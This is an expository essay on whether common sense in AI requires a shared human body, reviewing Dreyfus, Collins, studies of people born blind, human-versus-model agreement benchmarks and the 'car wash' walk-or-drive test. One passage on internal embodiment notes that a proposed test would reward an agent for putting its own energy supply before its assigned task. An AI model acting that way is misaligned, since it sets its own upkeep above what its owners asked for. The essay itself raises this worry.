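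*Anthropofabulation* is the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for the bias of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do (*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*). Critics examine the machine's results closely but pay little attention to how the human results were selected and scored. A leaderboard encourages this mistake if it credits "humans" with 100 percent when the average participant solves about half of the tasks. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a subtler version, in which researchers dismiss human slips as performance errors but expect a model to be almost perfect before they grant that it knows grammar.

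Someone who wants to use an AI system can reply that idealised competence is irrelevant. A patient with a wrong diagnosis is no better off if the model could have given the right one with a different prompt. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* describes a project in which GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical research. People would have needed about twelve years of working time. The AI was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1 percent of the errors, but a person still had to finish the job because of them.

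This reply is right about whether to rely on a system today, because that depends on how the system performs with the instructions, tools and time it will have in use. But the cause of a failure still matters for deciding what to do next. A hospital can give the system an email account in an afternoon, whereas a system that cannot judge the quality of a study may need retraining or replacing.

The people in the comparison should also be tested under the conditions in which they normally work. A hospital's alternative to an AI that reads scans is a radiologist with a good screen, the patient's history and a colleague next door. A study that gives radiologists a small image and ten seconds may reveal something about human vision, but the hospital needs to know how well they read scans at work.

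## The argument that common sense depends on a shared body and shared experience

Tests compare AI and humans on tasks that somebody has written down, but people also depend on one another for much that nobody writes down. A parent who asks a babysitter to put the children to bed doesn't add that the lights should go off and the front door should stay shut. The claim that the common sense behind this depends on a shared body and shared experience rests on an argument with five steps:

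1. Ordinary life relies on a great deal that nobody states.
2. People acquire this common sense through similar bodies, needs and upbringings.
3. A system without these has no other sufficient way to acquire it.
4. Such a system therefore lacks common sense.
5. People therefore cannot predict it as they predict one another.

Different authors have defended different steps. If every step holds, test results are weaker evidence about an AI system's other work than about a person's.

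### Dreyfus on relevance and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case for the first four steps in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he later expanded as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He mainly criticized what people now call good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI), in which programmers represent knowledge as symbols and write rules for manipulating them. Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had described skilled everyday activity as something people do without consulting rules.

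One of Dreyfus's arguments is about how people tell what is relevant. Suppose a programmer gives a household robot the rule that it should offer visitors a chair. The rule has exceptions, such as when a visitor has only come to read the gas meter or the chair has wet paint. These exceptions have their own exceptions, so the robot needs more rules to tell which apply. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their situation already matters to them. For example, someone with tired legs notices a chair before thinking of any rule about it.

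Chairs also show why Dreyfus thought the body was important. He pointed out that they would be no use for sitting if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, or if we had no tables, as in traditional Japan. A chair's purpose depends on human bodies and customs. A definition leaves out most of what people know about chairs, such as how to sit down on one or when it is rude to take the last one.

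GOFAI researchers tried to write such knowledge down. *AI with Common Sense* (Bauer, 2024) describes Cyc, a large project that has been collecting everyday knowledge in a formal database since 1985. Dreyfus expected it to fail. In a 2007 essay on why earlier attempts at a more Heideggerian AI had failed, he argued that a program would need a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. This is a demanding version of the premise that common sense requires a shared body and shared experience. But the requirement is for a model of a body, so a sufficiently detailed simulation might meet it.

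Dreyfus made a similar point about experts. He said that someone who has mastered the way surgeons talk to each other does not understand surgery unless they can also tell thousands of different cuts apart and judge which one is appropriate (quoted in Collins, 2007, *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*).

### Collins on language and community

The sociologist Harry Collins, who wrote that response, took the opposite view. He thought a person could learn to talk fluently about surgery, including the purpose of the cuts, without being able to tell them apart by sight. Collins calls this *interactional expertise*, the ability to speak the language of a practical field as its members do without being able to do the work. A hospital manager who has spent twenty years among surgeons may have it, and so may a good medical journalist.

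Collins's own example was gravitational-wave physics, a field he had studied for decades without practising it. In 2006 he and three colleagues published *Experiments with interactional expertise*, which included a test of this claim. Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered a set of technical questions, and nine other physicists in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

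The same researchers ran a version with colour-blind people, who answered questions as if they saw colours normally. Judges with normal colour vision found them hard to detect. People with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind were much easier to detect. This fits Collins's view, since colour-blind people grow up hearing others talk about colours, while few people grow up among the colour-blind.

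Collins and Dreyfus agreed on more than the surgeon example suggests. Both held that intelligence requires *tacit knowledge*, which people cannot acquire from explicit instructions. Riding a bicycle is a common example. They disagreed about how people acquire it. Dreyfus emphasised the body, whereas Collins thought the crucial element was *socialisation*, meaning learning by taking part in the language and practices of a community. He had put the alternatives into the title of a 1996 review of Dreyfus's book, *Embedded or embodied?*

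The difference is smaller for someone who wants to know how well a system can do a particular task. A person with interactional expertise could help plan a surgical department but should not perform surgery. Fluency is enough for tasks that consist of talking or writing, and Dreyfus's requirement matters more for a robot surgeon.

In 2007 Collins claimed that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation, unless someone found a way to embed it in "lived social life", which he said nobody knew how to do. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges spent five minutes chatting with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character. They took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Collins could reply that five minutes of small talk is not a well-designed test.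 Still, a language model learns from what a community has written without growing up in it, so the result is a problem for his version of the argument as well as for Dreyfus's.

### Madeleine and the minimal body

Much of the debate about how little body a person needs concerned Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was sixty, had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. Her family had always looked after her, and she had never used her hands, not even to read Braille. Other people had read to her all her life, and Sacks found her intelligent, eloquent and remarkably well read.

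Madeleine had never picked up a cup or seen a room, yet she could talk about them like anyone else. Collins took her as evidence that conversation can make up for most of what a body normally contributes. He distinguished the bodies of a community from the body of one member. Humans would not have a word for chairs if none of them could sit, but a person who cannot sit may still learn to use the word from those who can.

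Dreyfus replied that Madeleine had physical and emotional feelings, and that her body had an inside and an outside and could move around in the world. She could also hear, get hungry and feel someone lift her. Her case therefore shows that common sense does not require eyes or skilled hands, but it leaves open whether someone without a body could acquire it.

The philosopher Evan Selinger pressed this point in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), an article he wrote with Dreyfus and Collins. He found Collins's evidence valuable but argued that it understated how far experts depend on their bodies, especially when they first learn to speak. He challenged Collins to explain how an entity without a body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had shown less about the body's irrelevance than he had thought, but maintained that the body Selinger's argument needed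 was only "a vestigial thing".

Collins also proposed that researchers study how the ability to become socialised changes as the body becomes more minimal, for example by comparing people who lack one sense with people who lack two. This is more useful than asking whether something has a body, which sorts things into two kinds and ends the inquiry there. Dreyfus thought that both of the others had a point but that full understanding still required bodily engagement.

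### Selinger's narrower reading of Dreyfus

Selinger also questioned the scope of Dreyfus's argument. Collins reports that Selinger accepted that Dreyfus's approach shows GOFAI cannot succeed because its computers have no bodies, but denied that it can show anything about later computers built on different principles. On this reading, Dreyfus overstated his conclusion whenever he wrote as if intelligence in general required a body.

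Collins admitted that he had always taken Dreyfus to be making the general claim, and pointed to titles and passages that seem to make it. If Selinger was right, he said, his own disagreement with Dreyfus was smaller than he had thought.

The narrower reading matters a great deal for present-day AI, because a language model learns from examples of what people have said about chairs, visitors and meter readers. Nobody writes it a rule for when to offer a visitor a chair, so the regress of rules and exceptions does not arise in the form Dreyfus described. Anyone who accepts Selinger's reading and still holds that a language model cannot acquire common sense needs a separate argument.

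### How much common sense people share

The argument's least controversial premise is that ordinary life relies on unstated knowledge, but the argument also assumes that people share this knowledge. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania tested this assumption in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). According to their research group, CSSLab, 2,046 people each rated 50 claims drawn at random from a collection of 4,407. They said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

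The second question is included because people can rely on common sense only if they know others have it. For example, a driver who keeps to the right has to expect oncoming drivers to know the rule too.

Whiting and Watts found the most common sense in plainly worded, fact-like statements about everyday physical reality. Age and gender had no clear effect on how closely people's answers matched the majority's. According to Penn Today, neither did education or political leaning, but people who were good at understanding what others think matched the majority more closely. The group's CSSLab project page, *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, adds that people tend to overestimate how many others share religious beliefs, while their estimates for technical subjects are almost exactly right.

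Whiting and Watts looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of claims, and found that large groups shared very little. They call collective common sense "rare" in their abstract, which Lewis (2024) reprints in *Who Knows*. The result is partly due to the strict criterion. If 95 percent of people agree with a claim, ten random people have a 60 percent chance of all agreeing with it, but a hundred have only a 0.6 percent chance. The result also depends on a statistical model, because each participant rated only about 1 percent of the claims and the model predicted the rest.

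Two people can work together without belonging to a large group that agrees on everything. If each agrees with the majority on 80 percent of claims, and their disagreements with it are independent, they will agree with each other on 68 percent.

The choice of claims also lowers the agreement. More than a third of the collection consists of 709 aphorisms, 668 statements from political campaign emails and 290 from news media. One claim is "Lizzie Fletcher will be an effective leader", which few people would call common sense. The collection contains almost none of the common sense Dreyfus describes, such as knowing how to sit down, because people show it by what they do. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that all sensible people hold the same beliefs, but it does not refute the more modest premise.

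### Measuring common sense as agreement

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026), Nguyen, Watts and Whiting put the same two questions to 35 language models and compared their answers with those of the 2,046 people. Ordinary benchmarks of common sense have an official correct answer to each question, but the standard in this study is whatever at least half of the people who rated a statement said about it.

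Each person or model gets two results. *Consensus* (C) is the share of statements on which their own opinion matches the majority's. *Awareness* (A) is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's opinion, whatever they think themselves. The final score is the geometric mean of the two:

M = √(C × A)

For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up". Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, so it lost credit for consensus but gained it for awareness. Across all statements, GPT-5 had a consensus of 71.9 percent and an awareness of 79.6 percent, with a geometric mean of 75.7 percent.

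| | Released | Consensus | Awareness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Median person | | | | 79.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | July 2023 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues compared each of 35 models with each person on only the 50 statements that the person had rated. Twenty-five models fell below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5 percent of the people.

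These results are old by the standards of AI, since 34 of the models came out between October 2022 and June 2024 and only GPT-5 is later. But newer models in this sample were not reliably better. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model and the oldest in the table, scored higher than GPT-5. The models that people preferred in conversation did not score significantly higher either. The results therefore don't show whether the models of late 2026 have passed the human median.

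The scores also measure something narrower than most people mean by common sense. GPT-5's awareness score is almost eight points higher than its consensus score, so it lost more points by disagreeing with people than by misjudging what they think. Someone who rejects a popular aphorism after thinking about it has not shown a lack of common sense. The models had to begin with "yes" or "no", so they could not say that an aphorism was half true. The people also had a slight advantage, since their own answers helped to determine the majority. Counting a model's vote too raised GPT-5's score to 77.0, which is still below the median.

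Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6 percent of questions correctly on OpenBookQA, a conventional multiple-choice test of everyday science, compared with a published human score of 91.7 percent. But it scored higher than only about a third of people on agreement with other people's judgments. A model can know that a magnet attracts a zipper and still differ from most people on whether experience is imperative to run a country. Whether the model is ahead of humans or behind them depends partly on which of these counts as common sense.

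The study also offers some evidence on whether common sense depends on having a body. Almost all the models scored higher on statements of fact and statements about the physical world than on other statements. If lacking a body were the main obstacle to agreeing with people, one might expect the models to do worst on statements about the physical world. But people also agree with each other more on those statements, and a model may learn from text that sand is fine-grained without being able to help a robot sweep it up.

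### What people born blind know about appearance

Studies of people who lack part of the usual experience can test the premise about similar bodies and upbringings. The philosopher John Locke argued that someone born blind could learn to call marigolds yellow without understanding what yellow was, and might take it for a texture. Psychologists have since found that people born blind know a great deal about colour, including that orange resembles red more than it resembles blue. Even young blind children understand that only the eyes can perceive colours.

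Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, investigated where such knowledge comes from. They asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour, and calculated how closely the two groups' piles matched. They also measured how easy each feature was to describe, by checking whether sighted people used the same few words for it.

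| | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind participants did worst on colour, although it is the easiest part of an animal's appearance to describe. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that they infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers, but not what colour their breasts are.

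When blind and sighted participants ranked animals by size, the average order was nearly the same in both groups, but individual blind participants agreed with a separate sighted group's ranking only 50 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for sighted participants. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports that, in the same research, both groups knew that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

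Later work found that blind and sighted people agree more closely on how colour works in general. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that people born blind, like sighted people, understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour. They could also make such judgments about objects they had never heard of. Barratt, in the British Psychological Society's digest of the study, writes that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language.

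Even some odd associations seem to survive without sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

This evidence favours Collins on one point, because people who lack a sense can still learn much of what others learn through it. It also shows that they learn some things better than others. A blind person may know why bananas share a colour but not know which animals are white. An employer guessing what a blind colleague knows about animals would do well on shape and badly on colour, though the colleague's common sense would be fine in almost every other respect.

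People born blind are a poor model of a computer because they lack only one part of human experience. They still have hands, get tired and grow up in families that correct their mistakes, so research on them doesn't show what happens when all human experience is missing.

### What culture adds to the body

People in different places take different things for granted, so common sense must depend on more than having a human body. Bauer traces one explanation for these differences to the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico. According to Vico, all communities face certain problems, including birth, death and authority, but each has its own institutions for dealing with them. For example, whether a guest at a funeral should wear black, wear white or bring food depends on where the funeral is.

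Some societies also teach part of their common sense. Bauer notes that, until recently, Chinese schools taught *changshi*, the general knowledge that every young person in China should have. Such lessons don't fit the view that people pick up common sense only by living, since an outsider could study at least this part from a book.

The Pennsylvania studies cannot show how much common sense differs between cultures because nearly all the participants lived in the United States. Penn Today describes research on other societies as a logical next step. An AI system that disagrees with these participants might agree with people in Lagos or Osaka, so "below the human median" means below the median of this group.

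Cultural differences support the part of the argument about upbringing but weaken the part about the body. People with similar bodies can misunderstand one another badly when they have grown up in different places. They can also learn to get along, often after much explanation, which suggests that a newcomer can acquire common sense late and without a shared upbringing.

### Whether text is another route

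Even if people acquire common sense through their bodies and upbringing, something else might acquire it another way. One person may learn a city's streets by walking them for years and another may learn them from a map, and both can give correct directions to the station. The walker will also know which street floods and where it is unpleasant to wait at night, but the map reader will know this only if somebody has marked it on the map.

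People have written an enormous amount about hunger, burns, stairs, babies and hangovers, and they wrote from bodily experience. The premise that there is no other sufficient route to common sense is true only if common sense requires something that these records leave out and that a system cannot infer from them. The missing element must also make a difference to what the system does. If a system had never felt heat but always behaved as sensibly around a hot stove as a person does, an employer would have no practical reason to say that it lacked common sense.

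The blind participants' colour piles show how a gap can remain even when the information is available. English speakers can easily say that swans and sheep are white, but they seldom have a reason to. A language model reads far more text than anyone could hear, so it may come across facts that the blind participants missed, but it has none of their other experience to fill the gaps. The study of blind people cannot show which effect is larger, so researchers have to test the models themselves.

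Evidence about human brains doesn't settle the matter either. Reading a verb such as "grasp" can activate parts of the brain that control movement, and supporters of embodiment often cite this. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) separates three possible explanations. The brain's simulation of movement or sight may be necessary for understanding the word, may contribute to understanding without being necessary, or may be a side effect that contributes nothing. The premise holds only if the simulation, or something equivalent, is necessary for every possible system, which is a stronger claim than that it is necessary for humans.

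### Internal embodiment

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) defend the argument by focusing on what happens inside the body rather than on arms and eyes. Their paper, *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, discusses models that process images or video as well as text. It distinguishes *external embodiment*, which is interaction with the physical world, from *internal embodiment*, which is the continuous modelling of one's own internal state. In animals, internal embodiment includes sensing hunger or heat and keeping quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. *Neuron* published the paper in April 2026.

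Kadambi and colleagues' main example is a dinner guest who asks, "Where is the salt?" A person at the table understands this as a request, knows where the salt is relative to their own body, and prepares to reach for it and pass it. In their view, current models have none of these responses because the models lack an internal representation of a body.

They also point to failures in recognising *point-light displays*, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. People immediately see a person, but Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation. Later models recognised the upright figure, but in October 2025 GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to recognise it when it was rotated by 20 degrees.

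These examples support the conclusion less than they seem to. The salt example describes how people understand a request, but it doesn't show that a system couldn't understand it in another way. The dots are a test of vision, and Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better designs to fix such failures. If a model learned to recognise the dots without acquiring an internal state, then the lack of one would not have been the cause of the failure.

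Kadambi and colleagues propose direct tests of internal embodiment. In one, a model would control an agent whose energy and temperature rise and fall, and it would have to rest or look for food even when this interfered with its assigned task. In another, one agent's distress would affect a second agent's internal state, and researchers would check whether the second agent helped. They cite an earlier experiment in which simulated agents helped one another only when their internal states were linked in this way. Such a link can therefore produce helpful behaviour, but developers might get the same behaviour by rewarding an agent for helping.

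McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* that the researchers think AI needs something that plays the same regulating role as internal states do in people, though it does not have to reproduce human neurobiology. They expect this to make AI more predictable in unfamiliar situations and safer, because a system with something to lose would have a reason for caution. But it might also make AI less safe, because the first proposed test rewards an agent for putting its own energy supply before its task, which its owner may not want.

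If a functional substitute is enough, then common sense does not require a human body, and the premise is much weaker than Dreyfus's version. However, people understand each other's hunger because they get hungry themselves. A system that monitors its battery has an internal state, but the people around it do not share that state and may find the system's priorities no easier to understand than before. For internal embodiment to produce shared common sense, the system's states would have to resemble human ones closely enough that the same things matter to it.

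### What would settle the argument

Researchers could further test the claims about what people share and how they acquire it by repeating the agreement studies in other countries and by studying people with progressively less sensory experience, as Collins suggested. So far, the evidence suggests that people share less than they think and can learn more without direct experience than Locke expected.

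The main dispute is over whether a system could acquire common sense without a shared body and shared experience. Dreyfus argues that a computer lacks a skilled human body, Collins that it lacks a place in a community, and Kadambi that it lacks an internal state to regulate. All three are partly predicting what a system will fail to do without these things, so experiments on language models can count against their views. The claim that common sense requires felt experience, however a system behaves, is philosophical, and no test of behaviour could refute it.

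Whether a language model lacks common sense also depends on the definition. In 1958 the AI pioneer John McCarthy defined a program with common sense as one that automatically draws a wide enough range of immediate conclusions from what it is told and what it already knows. A system without a body or a community could meet this definition but not Dreyfus's, and it might score anywhere on Nguyen and colleagues' scale.

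The final step, that people cannot predict such a system as they predict one another, remains open even if all the earlier steps are true. A thermostat has no common sense, yet people can predict what it will do. A system might also know everything that people take for granted and still surprise them by how it uses that knowledge. Testing this step requires asking people to predict what a system will do and checking whether they were right.

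## What language models learn about the everyday world without a human body

Language models learn mostly from what people have written and have never had a human body, so researchers can use them to test whether records of human experience can replace the experience itself. If common sense depends on a shared body and shared experience, as Dreyfus and Collins argued in different ways, models should make mistakes about things people leave unwritten because everyone already knows them. Researchers have tested this by asking models how people experience things and by giving them everyday problems that depend on an unstated physical fact.

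### Rating words for sense and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four models rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body.

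The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They received nearly the same instructions as the people but kept replying that they had no biological body, so Xu and colleagues asked how much "human beings" experience each word. The answers show what a model has learned about human experience, and it could learn a great deal without having such experience itself.

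Because people disagree about such ratings, the researchers compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely those people agreed with one another, separately for each quality. The last column shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of quality | Example | Comparisons | No less similar |
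|---|---|---|---|
| General | How exciting is a flower? | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | How much do people experience a flower by smelling it? | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | How much do people experience a flower by moving their torso? | 20 | 2 |

The share falls from 57 percent to 17 and then to 10, but GPT-4 accounts for all six successes in the last two rows. The other three models never reached the human standard on any sense or movement. GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another on touch, vision and movements of the hand and arm.

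Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on movement, and the ratings are consistent with both. People may seldom describe their movements in words, which would leave little in text to learn from, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved.

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. If the images helped, the newer models should have improved most on qualities that people associate with sight, such as how easy something is to imagine, and they did. The strength of that association explained 70 percent of the variance in improvement between the two OpenAI models and 26 percent between the two Google models. However, the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways too. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so images may not be necessary for that level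 of performance.

### Newer ratings

The four main models in that study date from 2023 or earlier. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, many of them much newer. *Grounding* is the connection of a word or concept to perception, action, feeling or social experience. In one of their experiments, models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, taste and smell, emotion, and movement of one's own body. These are the correlations with average human ratings:

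| Model | Senses | Own movement | All 14 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

For comparison, two groups of people would correlate at about 0.87 across all the dimensions. The best models now come close to people on the senses but are still weak on movement. The finding about movement is less secure because it rests on a single dimension.

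Llama 3.1 learned from text alone, yet its larger version rates sensory qualities far better than its smaller one, so much of what the smaller model lacks must be available in text. Images did not help in the one model family that allows a comparison. The text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on sensory qualities, while Qwen3-VL 8B, which also processes images, scored 0.30.

Developers can also train a model on people's ratings directly. Wu, Conde and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026). They measured how closely the model matched people in which words it placed near each other, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training on English ratings raised the score for English words from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the same score to 0.58. Much of the improvement therefore carried over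 between languages. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the model's match with people on movement from 0.11 to 0.35.

The model improved at rating without acquiring a body. The ratings it learned from did come from people with bodies, which defenders of embodiment can raise as an objection, but so do all records of human experience, and the question is whether such records are enough. A better reason for caution is that a version trained on questions and answers instead of ratings hardly improved at rating, so the successful versions may have learned mainly how people use a rating scale.

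### Listing what comes to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues also gave the models a freer task, asking them to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". Another model sorted the answers into four categories. For "sympathy", "hug" counts as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association.

The researchers then checked whether, for example, the nouns that made people think of feelings had the same effect on the models. They calculated this correlation for each of the four categories and averaged the results. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average, about 0.38, compared with an estimated human ceiling of about 0.97. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26, so generally stronger models were no closer to people. The human lists came from a German study and the models worked with English translations,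 but a second experiment with 235 abstract English words gave a similar result, 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92.

The ceiling is a demanding standard because it compares the averages of two groups of people. In the second experiment, about 30 people listed properties for each word. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which relates the reliability of individuals to that of groups, one person's lists would correlate with the group's at about 0.5. The best model still scores below that, but by much less than it falls below the ceiling.

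Unlike individual people, the models differ from the human average in the same way. They listed more verbal associations than people did and fewer feelings and other internal states, and their lists resembled one another's more than they resembled people's. This could be due to overlapping training data or to the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, since models without that later training were moderately closer to people.

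On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78 percent of the human ceiling when they rated words and 32 percent when they listed properties. They did better at rating because each question named a dimension, such as emotion, and they only had to judge how strongly the word related to it. In the listing task, they had to bring up emotion without being prompted. A model can therefore contain information about how a concept relates to human experience and still leave it out of an answer.

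Chlapanis and colleagues found similar evidence inside two small Gemma 3 models, where some patterns of activity rose and fell with people's ratings of words. When they strengthened a pattern linked to social content in one of the models, the share of social properties in the lists it produced rose by 14.7 percentage points. The model already contained this information but normally made less use of it.

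These lists are weak evidence about competence at work, since an assistant can explain a law on sympathy leave without associating sympathy with a hug. The models and people mentioned things that can be seen, heard or touched about equally often, but the models mentioned feelings and internal states less often. This pattern fits Kadambi's emphasis on what happens inside the body better than the idea that models mainly lack eyes and limbs.

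### The car-wash question

In everyday requests, as in the listing task, nobody names the relevant consideration. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, but he should drive because the car has to be at the car wash. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, AI sceptics on social media took such answers to confirm that AI was not very intelligent.

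Felix Wunderlich of the software company Opper put the question to 53 models, asking each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 were right on a single run. When he repeated the question ten times, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

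The models' reasoning shows that a correct answer can be accidental. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning included the possibility that the car might need to go through the wash, but its answer was still "walk".

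Many people had objected that humans would fail too, so Wunderlich had the company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5 percent chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs, and the other 46 did worse.

This baseline is hard to interpret. The participants had two buttons and little reason to think for long, while the models had to write out their reasoning. Some people may have clicked without reading, although random clicking could explain all the errors only if 57 percent of participants had done it. Others may have pictured the car already at the car wash, but nobody asked participants to explain their choice.

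The percentages for people and models also measure different things. Wunderlich compares GPT-5, which was right in seven out of ten runs, with the average human, but the human figure of 71.5 percent is the share of people who were right on a single try. Most people might be right every time and the rest never, in which case hardly anyone would be as inconsistent as GPT-5.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

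A model may answer "drive" because it accounts for the unstated need to bring the car to the car wash, or because it tends to give that answer regardless. Removing the need for the car can distinguish the two. For example, if someone is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, the answer should change to "walk."

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 pairs of questions on this principle in *The Model Says Walk*. Each pair contrasts an action that respects the hidden condition with the obvious shortcut. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp reverses the right answer, because a couch is too heavy to carry. The table shows how often models and people chose the action that respects the condition.

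| | Condition applies | Condition removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

A perfect score in the last column is 1, and a model that always drives gets 0. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it acted on conditions that weren't there more often than people did. It ranks first of ten models in the first column and fourth in the last. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep. The raters were also trained and paid $35 an hour, which may partly explain why they did so much better than the 10,000 people with two buttons, although the two groups answered different questions.

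The models did worst on conditions that require something to be physically present, like the one in the car-wash question. When the condition applied, the ten models averaged 73 percent correct on this kind and at least 92 percent on every other kind. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also looked at how seven models with downloadable weights weigh distance against the hidden condition. They measured each model's preference for walking in log-odds,

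s = ln(p(walk) / p(drive))

and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did this for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. If a model treated the car as indispensable, s would stay below zero at every distance to the car wash. Instead, in all seven models the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way on both trips, and the car-wash curve was simply lower:

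s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

Here δ is a negative number that is roughly the same at all distances. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, was the only one of the seven that recommended driving. For coffee 10 metres away, its s is 0.9, a 71 percent chance of recommending walking. Adding its δ of about −2.5 gives −1.6, or a 17 percent chance. In the other six models, the short distance favoured walking too strongly for the hidden condition to outweigh it. GPT-OSS-120B was right mainly because it was less likely to recommend walking even without the hidden condition.

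### Knowledge that models have but do not use

Several experiments suggest that a model usually knows that a car must be at the car wash, even when it gives a wrong answer.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times under each of several conditions, this time with a distance of 100 metres. In one condition, Jo added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway. In another, Jo told the model to write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order, before answering.

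| Instructions | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Expert adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| Expert adviser, stating the situation and task first | 85% |
| Expert adviser, with both | 95% |

Stating the task first helped the model far more than adding facts about cars did. In all 17 successful runs the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it described it as getting the person there. Even without instructions, the model corrected itself in 95 percent of cases when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking. That question gives away most of the answer, but it works only if the model understands why the car has to be there.

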